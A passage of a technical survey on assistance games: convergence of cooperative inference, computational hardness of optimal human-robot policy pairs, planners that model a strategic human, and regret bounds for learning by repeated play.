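The iteration converges under mild conditions. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* shows that, for tables with as many messages as hypotheses, it converges if each message can be paired with a different hypothesis so that every paired entry is above zero. The teacher and learner then reach the same table, whose rows and columns each add up to 1. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* extends this to any finite table without an empty row or column. If the numbers of messages and hypotheses differ, the limit is a pair of tables, one for the learner and one for the teacher. Both results assume that all hypotheses are equally likely and that the teacher has no prior preference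 among messages.

For tables with equal numbers of messages and hypotheses, teaching becomes perfect exactly when there is only one such pairing. The grass example meets this condition because a human never crosses forbidden grass, which puts a zero in the table. Perfect teaching depends on that entry being exactly zero. If walking on forbidden grass has a weight of 0.01 instead and the other three entries are 1, the matching entries approach about 0.91 rather than 1, however long the players keep reasoning.

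### Greedier choices

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats teaching as a problem of optimal transport, which asks how to turn one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. Its version also rewards spreading choices out, and this reward matters less as a parameter λ grows. The solution comes from raising each entry of the starting table to the power λ and then rescaling. With the button table above, the matching entries end at 0.67 for λ = 1, 0.80 for λ = 2 and 0.97 for λ = 5. As λ grows, the players come to use only the pairing whose entries have the largest product, even if the starting table favors it only slightly.

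The cost is that small disagreements about the starting table can also become large. Wang and colleagues give an example with three messages and three hypotheses. The teacher's table is

1, 5, 0
0, 1, 6
0, 0, 1

and allows only one pairing, along the diagonal. The learner's table is the same except for a 0.1 in the bottom left corner. This makes a second pairing possible, with a product of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, larger than the diagonal's product of 1. At λ = 1, the learner gets the right hypothesis 41% of the time. As λ grows, this falls to zero.

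Always picking the single most probable option can fail even if both players have the same table. Suppose there are three buttons and three equally likely goals, and a press would give the robot these beliefs:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Button 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Button 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the human picks the button that gives her goal the highest probability, she presses button 1 for both red and blue, and button 3 for green. She never uses button 2, and the robot can't tell red from blue, so it brings the right object at most two-thirds of the time. Rescaling with a large λ gives each goal its own button, because it accounts for other goals that favor the same button. With only two buttons and two goals, this failure can happen only if there is a tie, since a button that is better for one goal is worse for the other.

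Wang and colleagues say the method of Fisac and colleagues has this weakness, and describe it as one step of rescaling followed by choosing the maximum. This describes the equations in the previous section poorly, since they require a full fixed point and take a maximum only for the robot's own action. The objection does apply to planners that stop after one greedy step. But in an assistance game, failing to separate two goals matters only if the robot should act differently for them, which it need not do for goals near 1/2 in the office-supplies game.

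### Regularised conventions

Starting from literal meanings makes the result depend on the procedure as well as on what the players want. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, object that such methods are highly sensitive to their starting policies and that their convergence is poorly understood. Their alternative builds the usual meanings into the objective. Each player maximises

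expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ default).

The default τ is a policy that represents how people normally use or understand the signals. The KL divergence measures how far the player's policy π departs from τ. For a single choice it is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same. Here a larger λ keeps players closer to the default, whereas in the work of Wang and colleagues a larger λ makes them greedier.

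In one example, a speaker has to identify one of several similar colours. Many codes would work perfectly, including one that calls a blue patch "purple" and a purple patch "green". The penalty discourages such codes but still lets the speaker say "blue" for a colour that would normally count as purple, if that is the clearest choice in the context.

Jacob and colleagues compute these policies with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to the average of the other's past policies, while pulling it towards the default. They show that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. This condition is looser than Nash equilibrium and allows the players' choices to be correlated. Each player's average policy also stays within roughly 1/λ of the default.

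Even with the penalty, there can be more than one equilibrium. In the button game with equally likely goals and a default in which both players match colours 60% of the time, there are two stable outcomes when λ is 0.1 for both players. In one equilibrium, each player follows the matched code more than 99% of the time, and in the other, each follows the crossed code about 99% of the time. The algorithm would find the matched one because its early steps lean towards the default, so the result still depends on the starting point. A penalty strong enough to exclude the crossed code also makes the matched one less reliable. When λ is 0.25, only the matched equilibrium remains, but each player follows its code only about 87% of the time, and the robot brings the right object about 77% of the time.

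Differences in effort and frequency can settle the choice of convention when the default meanings do not. Jacob and colleagues test a game with a short and a long expression, either of which could refer to a common or a rare situation. Their method assigns the short expression to the common situation, as people do. Similarly, if one button were harder to reach, the easier one would be assigned to the more common object. With the original probabilities of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for blue, and a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the far button, the average reward is 0.96 if the far button means blue and 0.94 if it means red.

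The method fits human data well, though its advantage over older models is small. On four sets of human judgements about what an expression refers to, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.960, compared with 0.951 for the Rational Speech Act model and 0.736 for a literal listener, each with its best settings. On a larger set of colour descriptions, it identified the intended colour 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the literal listener. These results are weak evidence about choosing between rival codes, because the people in these tasks already shared the ordinary meanings of the words, and no model had to infer which of two codes a speaker was using.

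## Why the best pair of policies is hard to compute

With two buttons and two objects, there are only 16 pairs of policies, and anyone can list them and pick the best. In larger games the list is far too long. Writing |X| for the number of things in a set X, the one-round game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in which the robot replies to a single human action, has this many pairs:

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ|.

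With 20 goals, 5 human actions and 10 robot actions, this comes to about 9.5 × 10¹⁸.

A problem can have many possible solutions and still be easy to solve. The number of routes between two cities is enormous, yet navigation software finds the shortest one in moments because it doesn't have to check them one by one. The difficulty of finding the best pair of policies therefore depends on whether that search has a similar shortcut.

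Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Four of its classes matter here, and each contains the one before:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
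- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. P and NEXP have been proved to differ.

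### When both players have secrets

The decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is the general model of a team planning under uncertainty. The players share one reward, but each must act only on its own observations. Assistance games are a special case of Dec-POMDPs.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first published in 2000) proved that, with two or more players, deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete. This holds even if there are fewer steps than states. So no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem exists, whether or not P equals NP. They expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

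The best pair of policies is hard to compute partly because each policy, as in a POMDP, must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, ten steps produce 2,046 such sequences. If each player has two actions, each has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to choose from.

Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to prove that no shortcut exists. The puzzle consists of some types of square tile, rules about which types may sit next to each other, and the width of a square grid. The task is to decide whether the grid can be filled without breaking a rule. The puzzle is short to write down, because a width of about a million cells can be written as a 20-digit binary number, but a solution has to include a tile for each of about a trillion cells.

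The puzzle can be turned into a game for two players. Chance picks two cells at random and reveals one to each player, one binary digit at a time. Each player then names a tile for their own cell. The players lose a point if their answers could not both come from one correct tiling, for example if they name different tiles for the same cell, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring cells. Neither player knows which cell the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding losses only if both answer from the same complete, correct tiling, which they can do exactly when such a tiling exists. For the million-wide grid, the game lasts about 80 steps, and a policy for it contains a trillion answers.

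Chu and Halpern (2018, first published in 2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, proved that a shared-reward game can be hard even if each of two players moves only once. They start from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause is true, where a clause offers three alternatives such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In their game, a clause and one of its three alternatives are drawn at random. The first player sees only which variable the drawn alternative mentions and declares it true or false. The second player sees only the clause and picks one of its alternatives. They earn 3 if the second player picks the drawn alternative and the first player's declaration makes it true. The second player picks the drawn alternative a third of the time, so they can average at most 1, and they reach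 1 only if a single set of declarations satisfies every clause. Deciding whether they can average 1 is NP-complete, and even getting within some fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

Both proofs need each player to have a secret, so neither applies directly to an assistance game, where the robot has none. The human sees everything the robot sees, so she can work out what it will do. Having one player who knows everything would not be enough to make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues show that a three-player problem is still NEXP-complete when one player sees the whole state but can do nothing with it, because the other two still have separate secrets.

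According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the team's problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if the players' observations together reveal the state and neither player can affect the other's part of the world or what the other observes. If the only restriction is that the team has a target state to reach, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

### The coordinator's problem

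Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn a team's problem into a problem for one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the players share. At each step, the coordinator gives each player a rule for choosing an action based on what that player privately knows, and the players then apply their rules.

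Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this method to turn an assistance game into a POMDP. The robot has no private information, so its rule is an action. Only the human knows her goal θ, so her rule assigns an action to every possible goal. In the sandwich-or-soup game of Malik and colleagues, a single move by the coordinator could be: "The human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot prepares bread." The coordinator does not know which meal she wants, but because it knows the rule, it can conclude that she wants soup if she prepares tomatoes.

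This also removes the circularity in Fisac and colleagues' equations. The coordinator chooses the human's rule itself, so it knows what each of her actions would mean before it computes any values. It can compare the values of different rules afterwards.

Each hidden state of the new POMDP pairs a world state with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that assistance games are exponentially easier than the general problem. It also follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, not on earlier history.

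The coordinator's list of actions, however, is very long. It can combine any rule from goals to human actions with any robot action, which gives

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

possibilities at every step. With four actions each and six goals, that is 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384. With ten goals it is more than four million.

An exact planner cannot cope with this for long. A plan for the coordinator consists of an action now and a further plan for each thing the human might do next. Malik and colleagues tested a version of their cooking game with two ingredients, in which each player can prepare either ingredient or wait. If there are two recipes, the coordinator has 27 actions and 27 × 27³ = 531,441 possible two-step plans. A third recipe raises these numbers to 81 actions and about 43 million two-step plans. The standard exact method discards plans that are never the best, but it still took 4.4 seconds with two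 recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four recipes it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB. (Malik and colleagues also found an update that removes the exponential list of actions, which the next section explains.)

### What the reduction to a POMDP proves

POMDPs are hard to solve in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite number of steps is in P if the agent can see the state but PSPACE-complete if it cannot. They also showed that even an agent with unlimited time to compute beforehand probably could not carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial memory and polynomial time per step.

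If the process has no fixed end, the general problem is undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case whether some policy earns at least a given amount. Bernstein and colleagues note that it is therefore undecidable for Dec-POMDPs too, since a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one player. Undecidability matters less in practice when later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95 and each reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 180 steps add at most 0.002 to a possible total of 20, so a planner loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

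None of this proves that assistance games are hard. The coordinator method translates them into POMDPs, which shows that they are no harder to solve than the resulting POMDPs, but they could be much easier. Finding the shortest route between two cities, for example, is easy, even though it can be written as an integer program and integer programming is NP-hard. The POMDPs that come from assistance games are also a special kind, because their hidden part, the goal, never changes. Fisac and colleagues claim only that reducing their equilibrium to a modified POMDP does not make it tractable in general.

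A proof of hardness has to go in the other direction, by translating a problem already known to be hard into an assistance game.

### A direct proof from maximum coverage

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave such a proof in July 2026. They start from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many different elements as possible. A city faces this problem if it can afford k fire stations and wants as many houses as possible to be within reach of one.

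They turn any problem of this kind into a one-round assistance game:

- Each element becomes a goal, and all goals are equally likely.
- Each set becomes a robot action, which earns 1 if the set contains the human's goal and 0 otherwise.
- The human has k actions, which have no effect on the reward and serve only as signals.

The robot has one reply to each signal, so it can use at most k different sets. If at least one of those sets contains the human's goal, she sends the signal that leads to it, and they earn 1. Otherwise, they earn 0 whatever she sends. If the human responds optimally, a robot policy therefore earns the fraction of goals that its replies cover. Finding the best pair of policies means finding the k sets that together cover the most goals.

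For any human policy, some fixed reply to each signal does at least as well for the robot as choosing replies at random, and an algorithm can find that reply quickly. So a fast method for finding nearly optimal policies, random or not, would also give a fast method for finding nearly optimal coverage.

*A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a collection has k sets that cover every element, even when the only alternative is that no k sets cover more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the elements, plus an arbitrarily small margin. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the best possible coverage larger than 1 − 1/e.

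For the assistance game, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish games where the players could succeed every time from games where they would fail more than a third of the time even with the best policies. No such algorithm can guarantee policies that earn more than about 63% of the optimum, either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give an algorithm that attains this figure, so the limit is exact. The limit applies to the worst case, and the same algorithm may come much closer to the optimum in a typical game.

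The game in the proof is about as simple as an assistance game can be. It has one round, the human makes no mistakes, sending a signal doesn't lower the payoff, and the designer can choose both policies, so the players can easily agree on a code. Longer and richer games include this one as a special case, so any method that solves all of them must also solve this one.

The best pair of policies is hard to compute when the human has many signals but the robot has many more actions. If she had as many signals as the robot has actions, she could use one for each action and tell the robot what to do. When she has very few signals, a computer can try every robot policy. With two signals and 1,000 robot actions, for example, there are only a million robot policies, and the human's best response to each is easy to find.

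Letting the players learn from experience does not remove the limit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a human and a robot who play the game repeatedly with changing goals. Suppose that in a polynomial number of rounds, each taking polynomial time, they could learn to average more than 63% of the optimum in every game. Anyone with a hard coverage problem could then turn it into a game, let the two learners play with randomly drawn goals, and inspect the policies they used. If some k sets covered everything, at least one pair of policies would probably reveal k sets that cover more than 63%, which no pair could do if no such sets existed. This would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem that never gives a false "yes". Such an algorithm can exist only if NP equals RP, the class of problems that algorithms of this kind can solve, which few researchers believe.

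The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that problems like 3SAT take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof refuting it. The hardness results above still stand, because they assume only that P differs from NP (or RP from NP) and rule out polynomial-time algorithms, not subexponential ones.

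### Six tools, three boxes and two buttons

Suppose the human needs one of six tools, each equally likely, and the robot can bring her one of three boxes. The large box holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left box holds 1, 2 and 5, and the right box holds 3, 4 and 6. She can only press button a or button b. They earn 1 if the robot brings a box that contains the tool she needs.

The robot can assign a box to each button, so the choice is between these combinations:

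| Boxes assigned to the two buttons | Tools she can get | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large for both | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/6 |
| Large and left | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/6 |
| Large and right | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5/6 |
| Left and right | All six | 1 |

(Using the left box or the right box for both buttons earns only 3/6.)

The best policy never uses the large box, even though that box is the most useful on its own. A planner that first picks the best single box and then adds the one that helps most will choose the large box and end up with 5/6. Checking every combination is quick in this example, but with 20 buttons and 100 boxes there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 different boxes.

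### Best responses are easy to find and can get stuck

If one player's policy is fixed, finding the other's best response in this game is simple. For each button, the robot considers the tools that would make the human press it, adds up the probabilities of those in each box, and picks the box with the highest total. For each tool, the human presses a button that will bring her a box containing it. In any one-round game, both calculations take polynomial time.

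An obvious way to search for good policies is therefore to alternate best responses, as in the office-supplies game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as one of the approximate methods that their reduction could justify. No step can lower the shared reward, but the process can stop at a pair that isn't the best.

Suppose the human presses a when she needs tool 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, and b when she needs tool 5. After a, the large box has the tool she needs in four cases out of five, the right box in three and the left box in two, so the robot should bring the large box. After b, it should bring the left box, the only one with tool 5. These policies earn 5/6.

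The human cannot improve on this either, because she already gets tools 1 to 5 and neither button will bring her tool 6. The two policies are mutual best responses, so alternation changes neither of them.

Both players have to change to reach the optimum. The robot would have to respond to a with the right box, and the human would have to start pressing b for tools 1 and 2. If only the robot changed, the average would fall to 4/6, because the human would still press a for tools 1 and 2, which the right box does not contain. If only the human changed, the average would stay at 5/6.

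The example relies on players keeping a choice that is already among the best. The human's two buttons tie for tools 1 and 2, which she can get with either, and for tool 6, which she can get with neither. If she broke these ties at random each time, she would eventually press b for tools 1 and 2 and a for tool 6. The robot's best reply to a would then be the right box, and they would reach the optimum.

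But this escape fails if one button is even slightly less convenient. Suppose pressing b lowers the reward by 0.01. The human now strictly prefers a for tools 1, 2 and 6, and still prefers b for tool 5. The robot's best replies are also unique. The players are stuck at a reward of about 0.832, while the best pair of policies would give them 0.995.

A designer could run the search from many starting policies and keep the best result. This often helps in practice, but by Feige's limit, no choice of starting policies can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum in every game if the whole search takes polynomial time.

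In longer games, the individual best responses can also become slow to compute. Even against a fixed human policy, the robot has to solve a POMDP, and exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. Alternating between best responses would then require solving a new POMDP every time the human's policy changed.

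## Algorithms that keep the joint problem

The coordinator in the previous section searches over every rule the human might follow, but it doesn't need to. The human knows the goal, so if she also knows how the robot will reply to each of her actions, she can work out what each action is worth and take the best one. An algorithm can do the same calculation for her. Malik and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to plan both policies before the game starts, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used it in 2026 for a human and a robot who learn by playing many rounds.

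### Working out the human's action

Malik and colleagues adapt value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, which builds conditional plans. Like the coordinator's plans, a conditional plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ the human might take. In their cooking game, one such plan is to prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepares bread, tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, and nothing if she prepares meat.

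For each plan, the method stores a list of values V(s; σ), which the literature calls an α-vector. Here s stands for the state of the world together with the goal, so the list says what the plan is worth under each goal. The method starts at the last step and works backwards, building longer plans out of shorter ones. When it evaluates a new plan, it already has the values of every plan that could follow. The value of a human action is therefore

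Q(s, aᴴ; σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V(s′; v(aᴴ)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A rational human takes the action with the highest value, which gives the modified Bellman update:

V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max Q(s, aᴴ; σ),

where the maximum is over her actions. The method does this separately for each goal. When the plans are complete, it averages each plan's values using the robot's starting belief and picks the plan with the highest average.

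The grass game with rewards is small enough to solve this way by hand. The human walks first, so a plan for the robot gives a reply to each path she might take. Each value in the table assumes she takes the better path for that goal.

| Reply if she takes the grass | Reply if she takes the pavement | Value if grass is allowed | Value if it is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | Stay off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
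| Stay off | Cut across | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut across | Cut across | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Stay off | Stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner chooses the natural code, in the top row, over the reversed code below it. Neither player had any reason to abandon the reversed code alone, but the planner compares whole plans, each with the human's best response, instead of improving one policy at a time.

The calculation also avoids the circularity in Fisac and colleagues' equations, because the plan directly specifies the robot's reply to each action. Her policy follows from the plan, and the robot's beliefs follow from her policy. The starting belief affects only the table's last column.

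Malik and colleagues prove that the plan found this way is optimal. Because the players share a reward, the coordinator could never gain by giving the human a rule that departs from her best action. The method reduces the computation in each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, the number of rules the coordinator would otherwise have to consider. With three human actions and six goals, that factor is 729.

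### When the human makes mistakes

For a noisy human, the update replaces the maximum with an average over what she might do:

V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Q) Q(s, aᴴ; σ),

where the sum runs over her actions and π(aᴴ | Q) is the probability that she takes aᴴ given the values of all her options. In the grass game with β = 3, this lowers the average for the natural code from 0.50 to 0.48, the same figure as for the noisy fixed point found earlier. The model of her mistakes need not be Boltzmann-rational. It can be any rule that depends only on these values, such as taking the best action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

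The proof of optimality assumes that the human takes her best action, so it does not carry over to this version. Suppose β = 5 and she has two actions, worth 1 and 0. Her average payoff is 0.993. If the robot improves its reply to the worse action, raising that action's value to 0.5, she chooses it about 8% of the time instead of 0.7%, and the average falls to 0.962. The robot can therefore gain by planning to respond badly to a mistake, because this makes the mistake rarer.

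Value iteration saves work by discarding any plan that is never the best one to follow. With a noisy human, a discarded plan could have been useful as a deterrent, so the method may miss the best overall plan. The best overall plan may also require the robot to act unhelpfully after a mistake, even though another action would be better at that point. Such a plan is not a fixed point in Fisac and colleagues' sense, because their robot always takes the best action for its current belief.

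### How much faster it was

The table compares the two updates on the two-ingredient cooking game from the previous section, as timed in 2018.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster, although it shortens the list of actions by a factor of only 27. The speedup grows with plan length because every longer plan contains several shorter ones. In this game, the coordinator has about 43 million possible two-step plans, while the robot alone has 81. An extra recipe lengthens each plan's list of values but doesn't add more plans, so the times in the last column rise slowly.

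### What stays exponential

The number of robot plans still grows very quickly with the length of the game. If Γ is the set of plans kept from the previous step, the next step creates

|Aᴿ| × |Γ|^|Aᴴ|

new ones, because the robot chooses an action and then a continuation for each thing the human might do. With three actions each, 3 one-step plans become 81 two-step plans and then 1,594,323 three-step plans. If the planner kept them all, a fourth step would create about 10¹⁹. Discarding plans that are never best reduces these numbers, but how far depends on the game.

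The number of human actions is in the exponent of the number of possible plans, so adding actions increases computation more than adding goals does. A third ingredient gives each player four actions and raises the number of possible three-step plans to 4.4 trillion. Malik and colleagues found that both methods slowed down much more with extra ingredients than with extra recipes. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

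The modified update only makes each robot policy quick to evaluate. Choosing the best policy is as hard as maximum coverage, even in a one-round game, so some exponential growth had to remain unless P = NP.

### Approximate planners

Larger games therefore need approximation. Point-based value iteration keeps only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs. Malik and colleagues adapted it and showed that its error is at most

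(highest reward − lowest reward) × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest distance between any belief the robot could reach and the nearest one in the sample, measured by adding up the differences in probability. This is a weak guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the total reward can be at most 20, and keeping the error below 1 requires ε to be below 0.0025. The method did much better than this in practice. Within an hour, it solved cooking games with five, six and seven ingredients, while the unmodified version found a plan worth 0 for the game with five.

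They also adapted a tree search called POMCP, which estimates values by simulating many games. For each goal, their version keeps a running estimate of what each human action is worth, and it uses these estimates to simulate the human's choices. With four ingredients and four recipes, 30,000 simulations gave an average value of 0.631, compared with 0.429 for ordinary POMCP and 0.511 for FV-POMCP, a version designed for teams. The reported spreads were wide, between 0.12 and 0.22, so the order is less certain than the averages suggest. The difference was clearer in a game where a scientist steers a Mars rover for part of the day and the rover acts alone for the rest. When the rover could move more than one step at a time, both other searches ran out of memory. The adapted search solved the game with two steps each in under two hours.

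Malik and colleagues also state that their tree search converges to the optimal value with enough exploration. They argue that the estimates of the human's values become correct in the limit, which leaves the robot with an ordinary POMDP. But her values depend on the robot's replies, which the search is learning at the same time, and the argument does not rule out both players' estimates settling on a suboptimal pair of policies. In the tools game where button b is slightly inconvenient, they could apparently settle on the pair worth 0.832, because each policy is the best response to the other.

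### Other planners with a strategic human

Later work extends the idea of deciding for one player at a time. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) study teams in which each member knows everything the member below knows, such as a convoy where each vehicle receives all the data from the one ahead. An assistance game is a two-member team of this kind, with the robot at the bottom. Their planner chooses the robot's action first, then chooses the human's action separately for each thing she might privately know, without losing optimality. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) applies one-player-at-a-time planning to teams in general.

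Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the long search, but only for games in which the human can signal every goal without losing any reward. Their algorithm takes time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ| and reports when a game falls outside this class. Laidlaw and colleagues handle far more goals than any of these planners, but they fix the human's policy before computing the robot's, so the human does not adapt to the robot.

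### Learning by repeated play

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop two parts of the original problem: exact optimality and long interactions about one goal. Their human and robot play the one-round game T times, and each round has its own goal. Both see the reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of each round. Unlike in the 2016 definition, the robot is allowed to learn from past rewards, because the next round may have a different goal.

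They measure success by assistance regret:

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most over the actual sequence of goals. Because of the hardness result in the previous section, the target is only about 63% of what that pair would have earned. If it would have earned 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is 5,689, and players who earned 5,500 have a regret of 189. A learning method works by this measure if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that average regret per round goes to zero.

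### The robot's policy as a set of pairs

To reach 63%, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a robot policy as a set of pairs, each with a human action and the robot's reply to it. The set can contain at most one pair for each human action. A rule like this, which groups items and limits how many can be taken from each group, is called a partition matroid.

For a given goal, a set of pairs is worth as much as its best pair, because the human knows the goal and will choose the action that leads to that pair. Adding a pair never lowers the value, and it helps less when the set already contains more. In the tools game, adding "bring the large box after a" to an empty set gives the human access to four tools. If the set already contains "bring the left box after b", the same addition gives her only two new ones, tools 3 and 4. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular,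 and algorithms can approximate their maximum efficiently.

The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the robot may mix its replies. It gives each pair of human action and robot reply a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights for each human action adding up to 1. When every reward is 0 or 1, a goal's value in this problem is the total weight of the pairs that satisfy it, capped at 1. Any weights that small changes cannot improve are optimal. The algorithm then uses the weights to draw an actual policy at random.

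Drawing boxes at random can lose some of the relaxed value. In the tools game, suppose each of the two buttons has a weight of 1/2 on the left box and 1/2 on the right box. Every tool is in boxes with a total weight of 1, so the relaxed value is perfect. If the algorithm draws a box for each button independently, half the time the buttons get different boxes and the human can get all six tools. Otherwise they get the same box and she can get only three, so the average is 0.75 of the relaxed value. The loss is larger when the weight is spread over more buttons. If each of n buttons has a 1/n chance of getting a box with the right tool, all of them miss with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. The guarantee of 63% comes from this worst case.

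### A steady human and an adaptable robot

In the methods described so far, a single algorithm chooses both policies, but in the repeated game the players have to choose separately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the joint algorithm herself, updating it with each goal she sees, and play her half of the result. The robot does not know which policy she has computed for it, so it runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. Each one tries replies to that action and learns from the rewards which ones work.

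Whenever the human's policy changes, some of what the robot has learned becomes out of date. The pair's regret is therefore at most the regret of the joint algorithm plus what the robot loses while catching up after each change. To keep this loss small, the human's algorithm should change its policy rarely and the robot's should adapt quickly. The human's algorithm usually leaves its weights unchanged and reuses one random draw in every round, so the policy changes only when the weights do. The number of changes then grows roughly like √T. A standard learner that follows k changes over T rounds has a regret of about √(kT), which is T^(3/4) when k = √T.

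The average shortfall per round thus shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so players need 16 times as many rounds to halve it. The bound also grows with the number of actions. With 5 human actions and 10 robot actions, it exceeds T for more than three million rounds, even without its logarithms and unstated constants. Since the players cannot lose more than 1 per round, the bound guarantees nothing until then. They may learn much faster in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

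### Announcing a new policy

The players can learn faster if they agree on a code before the first round. They draw a random string of human actions to serve as an alarm and choose a way to encode any robot policy as a sequence of human actions. Whenever the human's algorithm changes its policy, she plays the alarm and then the sequence for the robot's new policy, which the robot adopts at once.

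With 5 human actions, 10 robot actions and a million rounds, the alarm is 18 actions long and sending the policy takes 8 more, so the human gives up at most 26 rounds of reward for each change. The players draw the alarm at random after the sequence of goals is fixed, so the chance that she ever plays it by accident is less than one in a million. The robot no longer has to relearn by trial and error, and regret falls to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T in general. It is an open question whether players can reach this rate without first agreeing on a code.

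### Goals that react to the players

All these guarantees require that the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the previous rounds, regret grows in proportion to T whatever the players do.

Their proof uses a game in which the robot has to name the goal and the human has one signal fewer than there are goals. Suppose there are three goals and two signals. The players may randomise, but only independently, since neither can see the other's random choice. To get a goal right more than half the time, the robot must name that goal more than half the time after at least one of the signals. After each signal, the robot can name only one goal that often. So at least one of the three goals has a success rate of 1/2 or less, and the adversary picks such a goal in every round. Yet the rarest goal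 comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed pair of policies that ignored it would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time.

With three goals, the players could still meet the weaker target, because 63% of two-thirds is less than a half. With five goals and four signals, the best fixed pair succeeds at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is at least 0.506. The players can't meet this target because the adversary holds them to 0.5.

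People do not choose their goals to defeat their assistants, but what they want next often depends on what the robot has just done. For instance, if the robot has brought the wrong tool, the person may need that tool moved out of the way. The guarantees do not cover this ordinary kind of dependence either.

### What the algorithms ask of the human

The repeated-play guarantee holds only if the human follows her half of the method. After every round, she has to update a weight for each pair of actions (50 pairs in the example above). For the faster rate, she must also be willing to stop pursuing her goal and transmit a policy. This suits two machines better than a person and a machine. The robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards to follow its half, and it can still learn good replies to a person who has stable habits instead, but the result can then be far below 63% of the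 optimum. If there are ten equally likely objects and she always presses the same button, even a perfect learner brings the right one only a tenth of the time.

Each round is also a single exchange. A person building a house with a robot has one goal for hundreds of steps, and early steps can reveal what she will want later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions about one goal as an open problem. Malik and colleagues' planner handles them in small games, and it does not require the human to run a learning algorithm. But the human must know how the robot will respond to each of her actions, including several steps ahead, and a first-time user can't know this.

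## From a literal human model to one round of teaching

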